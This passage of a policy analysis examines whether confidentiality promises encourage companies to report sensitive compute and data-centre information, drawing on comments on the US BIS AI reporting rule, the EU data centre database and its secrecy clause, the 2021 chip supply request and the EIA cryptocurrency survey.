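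The public record may also leave out the most relevant passages. The Bureau of Industry and Security told commenters to clearly identify any confidential business information. A company that wanted to explain exactly how a leaked filing would expose its data centre would have good reason to mark that explanation as confidential or to tell officials in person. The public letters may therefore understate specific fears of theft. They also don't show what companies asked for in private or whether companies would have filed fully once the rule took effect.

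### How the rule's supporters answered

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported reporting but gave the bluntest warning about leaks, writing that they "would be a large security liability to the data centers". It argued that the sensitivity of the data was a reason to protect it carefully, not an excuse for insufficient reporting or oversight.

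MIRI proposed sorting the information into three tiers of secrecy. The highest tier would cover descriptions of cybersecurity measures, the locations of model weights, and "algorithmic secrets", technical insights that could help others build a powerful model. The middle tier would cover material such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which BIS could share with particular agencies or trusted partners but not publish. The lowest tier would cover general information that would do little harm if it got out.

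BIS's existing survey regulations give every answer the same "confidential" label. Sorting answers into tiers would let the agency spend most of its security budget on those that could do the most damage if leaked. Nearly all the answers about security, which accounted for most of the loss in the invented example, would belong in MIRI's highest tier. The scheme works only if BIS stores that tier separately.

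MIRI also wanted BIS to collect much more. It noticed that none of the four topics in the proposal dealt directly with clusters, and suggested adding a fifth on their location, capabilities, usage and security. Its suggested questions covered:

- the number and types of chips in each cluster, and the connections between them
- power consumption and long-term electricity contracts
- customers buying significant amounts of computing power, including some below the reporting threshold
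- which staff have access to the hardware, and how long the owner keeps its activity logs
- how and where to shut the cluster down, and who may order it

MIRI justified the last item by citing a fire at a data centre in France, where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because the site had no universal cut-off. The answers would help officials in an emergency, but they would also help a saboteur. MIRI's tiers would make a leak less likely, but its questions would make one more damaging, so together they could either increase or reduce companies' willingness to report.

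The supporters were close to the trade associations on how companies should submit reports and how often. Critics of email included one supporter, the Center for AI Policy, which suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead. MIRI supported quarterly reports but seems to have regarded a report every six months as the minimum, which CCIA and SIIA had both said they would accept. A compromise looks possible, except that supporters also wanted prompt reports of important developments in between. MIRI suggested a deadline of about a week, and Palisade Research, an AI safety group, suggested five days for major improvements in a model's abilities that posed imminent risks.

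Some supporters worried more about companies misleading BIS than about data theft. Palisade Research wanted employees to have a protected or anonymous way to tell BIS that their employer's reports were inaccurate. It also wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter and to choose them from a company roster. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposes a similar confidential channel, on the grounds that companies might give BIS whichever interpretation of their test results best suited their strategy.

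These proposals would raise the chance of detection, and the associations' requests would lower the chance of a leak. In the invented example, doubling the chance of detection and halving the yearly chance of a leak would cut the penalty needed for full reporting from $127 million to about $24 million.

Other proposals would make confidentiality harder to keep. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS share safety-critical information with other bodies, and perhaps become a clearing house for it. This could help if a company discovered a danger that another agency could deal with. But each recipient would hold another copy that somebody could steal, and might use it for its own purposes.

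Not every critic of the rule used the leak argument. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power as the threshold because a smaller model that performs better may be more dangerous. It also thought the rule would burden open-source projects, which often have no clear owner. It didn't mention leaks, and it agreed that collecting data on the AI industry would help the government. A critic looking for any available argument would probably have included security, though a think tank has no data centre of its own to protect.

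### A registry of individual chips

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked BIS to go beyond periodic reports and create a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States. The registry would list the individual chips in each cluster. Data centres would report the types and numbers of their chips, and chipmakers would report large purchases and who made them.

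This registry would cover more sites than the proposed rule, including more mid-sized cloud companies, because its thresholds would be lower. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out that BIS had raised the networking speed that counts towards the threshold from the executive order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. The institute wanted to use the original figure, and suggested that the threshold for computing power might be better at 10^19 operations per second than 10^20. A cluster running at 10^19 operations per second would need about 116 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

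The institute wanted chip sellers to keep a record of where their chips were, at first by asking customers. Within a year, sellers would have to check the locations electronically. One method is to send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The message must include a cryptographic challenge that only the right chip can answer, or another machine nearby could reply in its place. The institute thought this would require some new software and, at most, a firmware update to existing chips.

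These checks would make it harder to understate capacity, because BIS could compare a company's report with the seller's records. But the institute made no recommendation about protecting the registry. An intruder would learn much more from an exact count of chips at every site than from a rough location, and both the seller and BIS would have information about that count. If each copy had a 2% chance of leaking each year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one leaked within five years would be about 18%, compared with 9.6% for a single copy. Some large cloud companies also design their own chips, and might worry less about BIS having the count than about their chip supplier having it.

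### Customers' secrets and the cloud rule

Companies had objected more strongly to an earlier proposal. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring US cloud providers that rent out basic computing resources to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer's activity could result in training a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. The reports would include the customer's identity and cybersecurity practices, along with details of the training run such as its size and dates.

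BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, argued that these reports appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally prohibits providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Officials need a subpoena for basic details such as a name and address, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. SIIA (2024) made the same objection in a letter filed in April, and more secure storage at BIS would not have resolved it.

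Both associations also said that providers didn't have much of the information BIS wanted. Many cloud companies deliberately limit their own access to customers' data, and their contracts often require them to. SIIA added that foreign customers would be reluctant to describe their training practices, which they regard as confidential, and that they might move to foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines. Providers would then have to report information that their customers refused to give them. SIIA did therefore predict incomplete reports, but it expected customers to withhold the information, not providers. Many of those customers would presumably object to the US government reading the information at all, even if BIS protected it from theft.

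SIIA estimated that the customer checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It took the share of revenue that US banks spent on similar checks in 2019, about 5.2%, and applied it to the cloud industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. This is at best a rough guess, because there is no obvious reason a cloud provider would need to spend the same share of its revenue as a bank.

BSA made one argument about breaches, which concerned the records cloud companies would hold. BIS wanted providers to keep customer records for two years after an account was closed or last used. BSA said that holding data longer than necessary makes the holder a target, and asked for a maximum of 90 days. If the chance of a leak were 2% a year, the shorter period would cut the total chance from about 4% to 0.5%. The same reasoning applies to the copies BIS would receive, but BSA didn't ask BIS to delete those.

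As an alternative, BSA proposed that foreign customers report their large-scale computing directly to the US government, and that cloud providers only check that they had done so. The government would still hold a sensitive file, which suggests that a breach at BIS was not BSA's main fear. The proposal would spare cloud companies the legal conflict and the awkward conversations with their customers. A leak would also hurt the customers more than it would hurt BSA's members, which may be why BSA paid less attention to how the government would store the data.

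BSA accepted that customer checks could be useful if BIS aimed them at the most capable models. But it asked BIS to remove several reporting requirements, a stronger demand than any the three associations made about the cluster rule six months later. It also wanted BIS to drop the cloud rule's criminal penalties and rely on civil ones. The maximum criminal penalties were a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under section 705.

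Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the AI reports. They expected allied governments to worry about intellectual property and privacy if US cloud companies reported on their developers' models. They wanted BIS to first persuade allies to adopt similar rules, so that developers couldn't avoid reporting by choosing a provider in another country. In the meantime, BIS could modernise its computer systems and build a web portal for the filings.

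They also pointed out that a developer might be able to split its work among several cloud providers. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure BSA suggested, a developer could divide a training run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations equally between two providers. Each would handle only 0.9 × 10^26, so neither would have to report it.

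## The European data centre database

BIS never ran its quarterly registry, but the European Union has collected yearly reports from data centres since September 2024 to measure their environmental footprint. The reports also cover who runs each site, where it is and how much equipment it holds, which makes this database the closest thing to a compute registry in operation. The EU promised operators secrecy in law before the first reporting deadline, so their response is some evidence of what such a promise achieves.

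### What operators file

The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The Commission, the EU's executive, wrote them under powers it received from the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. They apply to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt. By 15 May each year, operators report on the previous calendar year, with a separate filing for each site. The first deadline was 15 September 2024. A filing includes:

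- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date
- the redundancy of its power supply and cooling, meaning the spare components that can take over if others fail
- its floor area, the power demand of its computing equipment, and its energy use over the year
- its use of water, refrigerants, renewable energy and waste heat
- the processing capacity of its servers, its storage capacity and its data traffic

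The database is weakest on AI computing. It measures processing capacity with a benchmark called SERT. Before the rules were final, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) warned that SERT leaves out accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY wrote with two research institutes, came to a similar view after the first round of reporting. Installed power better indicates how much AI computing a site could do.

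Operators don't have to describe their guards, locks or network defences, and they don't report customers or future training runs. The database therefore holds little of the information that would make a leak of BIS filings dangerous. Redundancy levels might help a saboteur, since a site with no spare cooling is easier to knock out. But fear of theft should be weaker here than it would be for BIS's registry, so it is a less likely explanation for low compliance.

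The public sees only aggregates, which the European Commission shows on an online dashboard. These include the number of reporting sites in each country and those sites' total power, energy and water use. The Commission may publish national averages for a type or size of data centre only if at least three sites contributed.

The regulation sets no such minimum for national totals. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site in the first round, so a national total for any of them would be that site's figure. The consultants said they withheld national figures based on fewer than three sites. Yet their report gives an average efficiency for Finnish data centres between 500 and 1,000 kilowatts, only two of which had reported, so the published figure could reveal something about those sites without a data breach.

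### How the secrecy clause got in

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the regulation's confidentiality clause to the companies it protects. The two journalists, from the cross-border reporting team Investigate Europe, found that the Commission's December 2023 draft provided for publication in aggregated form, and that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE each responded in early 2024 by proposing the same new article on confidentiality. DIGITALEUROPE's members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

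A promise to publish only totals doesn't stop someone from requesting the records behind them. EU law lets people request documents from the Commission, and a separate directive gives them access to environmental information held by national authorities. The industry's proposed article would require officials to treat all those records as commercially confidential under both laws.

The Commission adopted the final regulation on 14 March 2024. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's information secret, as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners". The paragraph differs by only a few words from the one in DIGITALEUROPE's submission. The regulation's introduction also includes most of a justification the association drafted, but the industry did not get everything it asked for.

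| What DIGITALEUROPE requested | What the final regulation did |
|---|---|
| Keep each site's reported data confidential, even if someone requests it | Adopted almost word for word |
| Apply the same secrecy to efficiency scores calculated from the data | Left these scores out of the clause |
| Erase each site's data within two years | Set no deadline for erasure |
| Remove ten of the indicators | Removed two and kept eight, including data traffic |

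Deleting the data early would have limited the damage from a breach more than the clause the Commission accepted. According to the European Commission's assessment, the data may be deleted after ten years, and many national authorities also keep it for up to ten. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from a leak was more than four times as high over ten years as over two. The Commission wants to keep the data longer so it can follow trends, but anonymised records would probably be enough for that.

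### Rivals, campaigners and attackers

DIGITALEUROPE mainly feared lawful disclosure. It justified the confidentiality article by saying that competitors and NGOs might use access requests to obtain data from the Commission, and it said it wanted early erasure to prevent public disclosure. The confidentiality section of its submission doesn't ask for encryption, access controls or security audits.

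The trade secret argument was that a competitor that knew how many racks a site contained could work out what hardware the operator used and what services it provided. DIGITALEUROPE said the risk grew when several indicators were available together. This is plausible, since power, floor area, storage and traffic together reveal much more about a cloud company's business than any one of them. According to Schmidt and Joyner, Microsoft also cited commercial interest.

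Physical and cyber security also came up briefly. DIGITALEUROPE warned that releasing figures on electricity use and data traffic could show "bad actors" which strategically important sites to attack. Here too, the attacker would be reading published data, not breaking into the database. Concern about theft is mainly implied, in a passage on colocation, where customers install their own servers in somebody else's building. These customers would have to give the building's operator sensitive data, and DIGITALEUROPE worried about what would happen to it afterwards.

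The companies may still have worried about hackers. American trade associations asked BIS for secure storage, but American law already protected the filings from publication. In Brussels, the companies lacked that protection and asked for it first. Both sets of requests are consistent with companies asking for whatever protection they lack.

DIGITALEUROPE also came closer than the American associations to making its cooperation conditional. It said reporting of the long list of indicators should be delayed until the Commission clarified how it would keep business information confidential. But most of its submission was about other complaints, including short notice, duplicate reporting to national and EU authorities, and indicators that nobody had consulted the industry about. Two members, Danfoss and Siemens, disagreed with the request to remove indicators. Both sell equipment that makes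 buildings more efficient, so they may have expected to gain from closer measurement.

### The dispute over the Aarhus Convention

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention. This international treaty gives the public a right to environmental information. Authorities can refuse a request to protect commercial secrets, but must interpret that exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. The exception is even narrower for information about emissions.

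The scholars mainly object that Article 5(5) settles every case in advance. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should determine case by case what deserves protection. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, said he could not recall a comparable case in two decades. The scholars' argument seems strongest for water use. A town with a water shortage has an interest in knowing how much a local data centre uses, and a competitor would probably gain little from that figure. Electricity use is a harder case because it reveals the scale of the operator's business.

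Case-by-case decisions would make the promise less useful to operators, though, because a company deciding whether to file wants to know beforehand what will stay secret. A blanket rule provides that certainty, but it also makes the clause vulnerable in court. If judges struck the clause down, people could request records that operators had filed while relying on it, and authorities might still have those records ten years later. A cautious operator would therefore not treat the promise as certain, even if it trusted every official involved.

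The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly true, because the draft already allowed only aggregate data to be published. But the draft of Article 5, as DIGITALEUROPE reproduced it, did not mention refusing access requests. An unnamed EU official said the Commission had received many comments on this and adopted a text reflecting them. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information, and DIGITALEUROPE did not respond.

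In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they were obliged to keep individual sites' data confidential. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament responded to these revelations in May 2026 by writing to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to delete what they called Microsoft's amendment. The Commission was revising the regulation at the time and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

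Sources close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another defence of the clause. They said the Commission believed internally that operators might stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if it published each site's information. The filings offer some evidence on whether confidentiality makes operators more likely to report.

### Who filed

The European Commission's assessment counted 770 data centres that had reported for the first round by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. It estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, so about 35% had reported. Schmidt and Joyner give the share as 36% of eligible sites. Six countries contributed no usable data. The table shows some of the larger markets.

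| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share | Reporting sites above 500 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 262 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 114 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 39 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 37 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 21 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 7 |
| All EU countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 608 |

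Germany accounts for much of the total, and in the rest of the EU only a quarter of estimated sites filed. Germany has its own reporting law, passed in November 2023, which covers data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. DIGITALEUROPE's submission suggests that national reporting was under way by January 2024. German operators therefore had more practice, and probably more reason to expect officials to notice if they didn't file. The lower threshold also raises Germany's count by including smaller sites.

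None of these percentages is a true compliance rate. The estimate of 2,199 includes data centres of every size, because nobody knows how many exceed 500 kilowatts. The 770 that reported also include sites below that threshold. The 608 above it make up 28% of the estimate, but this understates compliance if many of the sites that did not report were too small to be required to.

If the estimate of 2,199 is right, about 72% of all data centres would have to be below the 500-kilowatt threshold for the 608 filings to represent full compliance. At least 45% would have to be below it for half of the eligible sites to have filed. Neither can be ruled out, but only about 14% of the sites that reported their power were below the threshold. Small sites were less likely to report, so their true share is probably higher, though 72% would be surprising.

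The total is also uncertain. The consultants relied heavily on Data Center Map, an online directory in which operators list themselves. By August 2026 it listed almost 2,800 sites in the EU, according to Eunews (2026), though some of the increase must be new construction. The assessment counts 456 data centres in Germany in one place and 529 in another, so the country's reporting rate would be either 73% or 63%.

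Many filings contained errors. The assessment puts the share of reliable reporting sites at 77% in one passage, but its count of problem sites implies 80%. A common test divided a site's yearly energy use by its installed power to find how many hours it would have had to run at full load. Some results exceeded 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The average site reported about 17 megawatts of installed equipment, but its average energy use implied a constant draw of only 2.3 megawatts. At least one operator probably entered watts instead of kilowatts, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to hide capacity.

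Figures for later rounds are less complete. The Netherlands published second-round reports from 104 data centres, 24 more than in the first, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Uptime, which advises the data centre industry, cites estimates of 184, 194 and 289 for the total number of data centres in the country, which puts the Dutch reporting rate between 36% and 57%. Of the sites that reported, 27% left out their energy use.

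A year later, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) described the second round across the EU as "compromised by concerns over confidentiality". That could mean underreporting by operators, or that authorities collected the data and then withheld it.

### Why so many sites were missing

The assessment attributes much of the gap to governments. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. All 18 Irish sites that reported were above the threshold. Fear of leaks seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between Irish and German reporting, especially since some of the same companies operate in both countries. Reporting rates ranged from zero to 73% under the same secrecy clause, and differences in national administration explain that range much better than fear does. These differences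 don't fully excuse the operators, because the regulation required them to report directly to the EU database if their country had no scheme of its own.

The platform was late and hard to use. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted it ready by 1 March 2024. It opened in September 2024, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), so operators had at most two weeks before the deadline. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about the reporting scheme called it difficult or fairly difficult. Some operators couldn't see parts of the form in the Firefox browser. These problems explain late filings better than missing ones, since the assessment still accepted reports nine months after the deadline.

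Operators also risked little by ignoring the law. The regulation itself sets no fines, though according to the assessment some national schemes include penalties. Even where penalties existed, officials had no complete list of operators to check the filings against, so an owner who did not report could reasonably expect to go unnoticed. A registry that relies on companies to register themselves will have this problem in its first years.

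Some operators didn't have the data. Colocation companies, which ran more than half of the reporting sites, often can't see their customers' data or aren't allowed to share it. The American cloud providers that BIS wanted to report on their foreign customers had the same problem. The regulation let colocation companies gather figures from customers through an anonymous internal system, and it accepted estimates for the first two rounds. Missing customer data could explain an incomplete filing, but an operator could still have reported its address, floor area and electricity use.

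The German figures also cast doubt on this explanation. About 49% of colocation sites reported, compared with 60% of enterprise sites, which serve a single company. But only 21% of co-hosting sites reported, even though their operators provide the servers and should know what they have. The comparison is rough because 105 of the 335 German sites that reported don't appear in any of these three groups.

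Companies that oppose regulation had a further reason to report badly. The Commission is considering minimum performance standards for data centres and plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) called such standards premature, partly because several rounds of reporting had not yet produced robust baseline data. Poor filings support this argument for delay. There is no evidence that companies filed badly on purpose, but they would have this incentive even if the database were perfectly secure.

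The assessment does not list fear of leaks among the reasons for not reporting. This omission is weak evidence that fear of leaks was not a reason, since the consultants mostly heard from people already engaged with the scheme. When asked how to improve the scheme, users mostly suggested simpler forms, clearer definitions and easier uploads, but they also asked the Commission to keep protecting sensitive business information.

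### What operators left blank

The figures missing from the filings are a better test, because a company that fears disclosure should leave out its most sensitive figures first. DIGITALEUROPE had identified electricity use as one of these. In the first round, about 97% of reporting sites gave a valid figure for total energy use, and more than 90% gave their installed power. Operators most often left out the average temperature of their waste heat (27%) and the energy from their back-up generators (22%). Those figures are hard to measure and not very sensitive, so operators more likely lacked the data than feared disclosing it.

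This test has two weaknesses. The assessment doesn't give response rates for data traffic or server capacity, which may be more sensitive than electricity use. The most fearful companies may also not have filed at all, so a count of blank answers would miss them.

In the first round, 31 of the 85 reporting sites in the Netherlands gave no installed power that the consultants could use. That is 36%, compared with 6% in the rest of the EU. In the second round, 27% of Dutch sites left out their energy use. These sites had 48% of the reported floor space, so they were about two and a half times as large as the others on average, and a large operator certainly knows how much electricity it buys.

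Uptime considers the Netherlands the most transparent member state in how it publishes the data. Dutch operators may therefore have expected competitors to read their figures, and the largest had the most to hide. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to make site information public but exempts trade secrets, so some blanks may be figures that operators gave officials but kept out of the public version. In either case, the Dutch pattern looks more like fear of publication than fear of theft. It supports the Commission's view that publicity would reduce the data it receives, though Dutch operators mostly seem to have left boxes empty rather than stopped reporting.

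This is still only one country, and its operators may differ in other ways. The EU gave every operator the same promise before anyone filed, so there is no comparison group without it. Without Article 5(5), reporting might have been even lower, or the same. Unless a very large share of Europe's data centres are too small to have to report, the confidentiality promise was not enough to produce full reporting. The case provides almost no evidence about security commitments, because the regulation contained none. The assessment describes access controls on the Commission's database and encryption on some national ones, but operators had no independent audit to rely on.

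### Public labels from 2027

The European Commission kept the secrecy clause but has decided to publish more about each site. On 21 September 2026 it released the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give every reporting data centre above the threshold a public label. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object, but they can't amend the text.

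The label will show two efficiency ratios, each with a grade from A to G, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the site's water use divided by that same equipment energy. A PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one above 1.9 gets a G. In 2024, DIGITALEUROPE had wanted Article 5(5) to cover calculated scores of this kind.

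Everything about a site that isn't on its label stays confidential, including total electricity use. DIGITALEUROPE had argued in 2025 that publishing this total would let competitors deduce a site's computing capacity and customer base, though it accepted that PUE and WUE should be on the label. The Commission also dropped the requirement to report data traffic, which the association had opposed since the first draft. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026), the main change from the draft of the new rules to the final version was the addition of nuclear energy, so the campaign against secrecy doesn't seem to have achieved much at that stage. CCIA's *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) criticised the scheme the same day, but its headline doesn't mention confidentiality.

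The ratios may allow anyone who knows a site's water use to calculate its electricity use, which the Commission is keeping secret. Suppose a label shows a WUE of 0.5 cubic metres per megawatt-hour and a PUE of 1.2, and a local water company's records show that the site used 50,000 cubic metres that year. Dividing the water use by the WUE gives 100,000 megawatt-hours for the computing equipment. Multiplying that by the PUE gives 120,000 megawatt-hours in total, or an average draw of nearly 14 megawatts. The calculation wouldn't work for sites that use almost no water, or where the water company keeps its records private.

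The labels will also provide a rough test of the Commission's fear that publicity would drive operators away. A data centre gets a label only if it has submitted the required data, so filings for the 2027 round will show whether operators stop filing once part of the record becomes public. An operator with an inefficient site might stop to avoid the embarrassment of a public G rating rather than to protect trade secrets. If efficient sites stop filing too, concern about trade secrets becomes a more likely reason.

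## Cases in which companies refused, sued or filed partial answers

European officials couldn't be sure why so many data centres were missing, because operators that don't file rarely say why. Companies that openly withhold information usually give a reason, and two American cases are documented well enough to compare those reasons with what the companies did. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers for details of their sales, and the largest in Asia answered without naming their customers. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report on their sites, and the miners sued.

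### The 2021 request to chipmakers

Many companies refused to give the US Commerce Department business data during a worldwide chip shortage that had forced carmakers to halt production, Fortune (2021) reported. Officials had spent months asking companies how they allocated their supply, to find out whether anybody was hoarding chips.

The department then put its questions in writing, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). BIS, which later proposed the AI reporting rule, published the request on September 24 and set a deadline of November 8. Answering was voluntary. There were 26 questions, half for companies that make or supply chips and half for companies that buy them. The most sensitive ones for a chipmaker concerned:

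- the top three customers for each product with a large backlog of orders, and each customer's share of sales
- the past month's sales of those products, and where the company made and packaged them
- stocks and delivery times
- how the company divided its supply when it couldn't meet demand
- whether it planned to add capacity, and when

BIS promised to protect business secrets from disclosure, but only if companies followed its instructions. A company had to mark every sensitive page, cite a legal basis for secrecy and write a second version without the secrets. The second version went on Regulations.gov, the government's public website for comments on proposed rules. Companies uploaded the confidential version through the same website, marked by "BC" at the start of the file name. BIS didn't explain in its request how it would store the files or keep intruders out.

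In theory, companies would have had better protection if BIS had required them to answer, because all answers to its mandatory surveys are automatically confidential.

### Why the chipmakers objected

The request alarmed companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which feared for their trade secrets, competitiveness and customers' trust. Local investors in TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, applied to a Taiwanese court for an injunction, according to Caixin Global (2021).

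*South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) gave the fullest account of the South Korean objections. Three days before the deadline, two people briefed on the matter told Lee and Yang that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two biggest makers of memory chips, would leave out detailed information. One said that if everything Commerce wanted leaked, it would be "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another".

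Disclosing inventories is riskier for makers of memory chips than for makers of made-to-order chips, because one memory design goes into many devices and buyers can switch suppliers fairly easily. A buyer who knew that a supplier had a full warehouse could demand a lower price. Memory chips were also not in short supply, so Samsung and SK Hynix had more to lose from answering than most chipmakers did, and their answers were less useful to the Commerce Department.

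The source's word "leaked" could include theft, but the harm described would come from customers and rivals reading the data. An analyst at SK Securities, which is not affiliated with SK Hynix, raised a different problem, telling Lee and Yang that giving the US government information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks. If that was the companies' concern, they feared disclosure to Commerce itself, and a promise to keep the files from the public or hackers would not have addressed it.

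### A threat and a compromise

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened from the start to make compliance compulsory. She told industry representatives in September that she didn't want to do that, but that if they didn't comply "they'll leave me no choice". She also called the heads of the major chip producers. On the day of the deadline she told Bloomberg that they had all promised to comply, and repeated that she would use the Defense Production Act if necessary.

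The table below draws on Bloomberg, Lee and Yang, Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) and The Asia Business Daily.

| Company | What it left out | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | All customer-specific information | Customers' confidentiality |
| Samsung | Customer information and the size of its stocks; it marked everything else confidential | Contracts with customers |
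| SK Hynix | Customer details and other sensitive information; it marked part of the rest confidential | Customers' trust |
| Tower Semiconductor (a unit of the Israeli company) | Customers' names, though it gave their industries | None reported |
| ASE (Taiwan) | Most columns of the public form; it attached a data sheet that the public couldn't open | None reported |
| Hyundai and Kia | Everything, since they reportedly didn't file | Reportedly decided after consulting the South Korean government |

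Most of these companies filed partial answers with Commerce's knowledge. Samsung said it had consulted the department before omitting its customers from its filing. Hankyoreh reported that when companies balked, the government let them group their sales into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile". ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* likewise describes Commerce as softening its demands. So the companies gave less information than Commerce first requested, but perhaps as much as it was willing to accept.

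ASE's blank columns may not be underreporting, because its answers could have been in the attached sheet. ETNews found that about 40 companies had filed publicly and that most gave no customer information, but they too could have put it in an attachment. The statements from TSMC and Samsung are better evidence of withholding, because both companies said they had disclosed no customer information and neither made an exception for the confidential version.

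Samsung's contracts were a sufficient reason to refuse a voluntary request, but they wouldn't have excused it from a mandatory BIS survey. Confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so an order from Commerce might have solved Samsung's stated problem. As far as its public statements show, Samsung did not ask for one. It may have preferred to keep its customers' names private and used the contracts as a polite reason to refuse.

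The confidentiality promise seems to have had some effect. Samsung gave Commerce information that it kept from the public and presumably would have withheld if all filings had been published. But it still didn't name its customers. This fits the model of a firm that decides item by item what to disclose, though Commerce's compromise makes the evidence hard to interpret. Once the department had agreed to accept sales by category, companies had little reason to name customers, even if they trusted BIS to protect the file.

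### How Commerce judged the answers

In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported more than 150 responses, including some from nearly all the major producers, and called both the quantity and the quality of the information high. The department said it was also following up with companies that hadn't responded and with those whose answers were less comprehensive than their peers'.

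Raimondo told reporters that "in a few instances" the Commerce Department hadn't got what it needed and would approach those companies one by one (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). She declined to name them and again mentioned her legal authority to demand answers.

Commerce could answer its main question without customer names. It found that the biggest bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity, and that buyers' typical stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Raimondo also said the survey had produced no evidence of hoarding, but that finding is weaker because a list of each product's largest customers would have been one of the best ways to find a hoarder. Without one, Commerce had to rely more on what buyers said about their own stocks, and a buyer with a secret stockpile could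 have ignored the voluntary request.

Raimondo's threat probably helped, since months of meetings before it had ended in refusals and nearly every major producer filed something afterwards. But Commerce had also replaced general appeals with specific questions, offered a confidential channel and had a cabinet secretary personally call chief executives, any of which could have made a difference. A voluntary request carries no fine, so in the model's terms the companies risked only goodwill and whatever losses a later order might bring, and they filed enough to protect themselves against both.

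Shepardson also reported that Commerce was sharing its findings with foreign governments. The findings were presumably totals and averages, which wouldn't identify a Chinese customer. Still, a company worried about where its answers might go could take this as a reminder that BIS was not the only audience.

### The cryptocurrency survey

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that compete to earn new coins by solving numerical puzzles. The machines that mine Bitcoin can't train AI models, but a mine resembles an AI data centre in its power use and its dependence on thousands of specialised chips. The EIA's survey of these sites was therefore much like a compute registry.

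The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) set out its plans in its *Supporting Statement*, which agencies must prepare when they ask the White House's Office of Management and Budget to approve a survey. EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used as much as 2.2% of US electricity and worried about strain on the grid. It proposed to survey 82 companies every month from February to July 2024, and this time they would have to answer.

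The EIA survey required a company to give the name, address and geographic coordinates of each facility, its total electricity use and the share that went to mining, according to TheEnergyMag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024). The company also had to name its electricity provider and its top five energy suppliers. EIA planned to publish statistics on the number and age of the machines and on their hash rate, a measure of computing power that counts the guesses they make per second.

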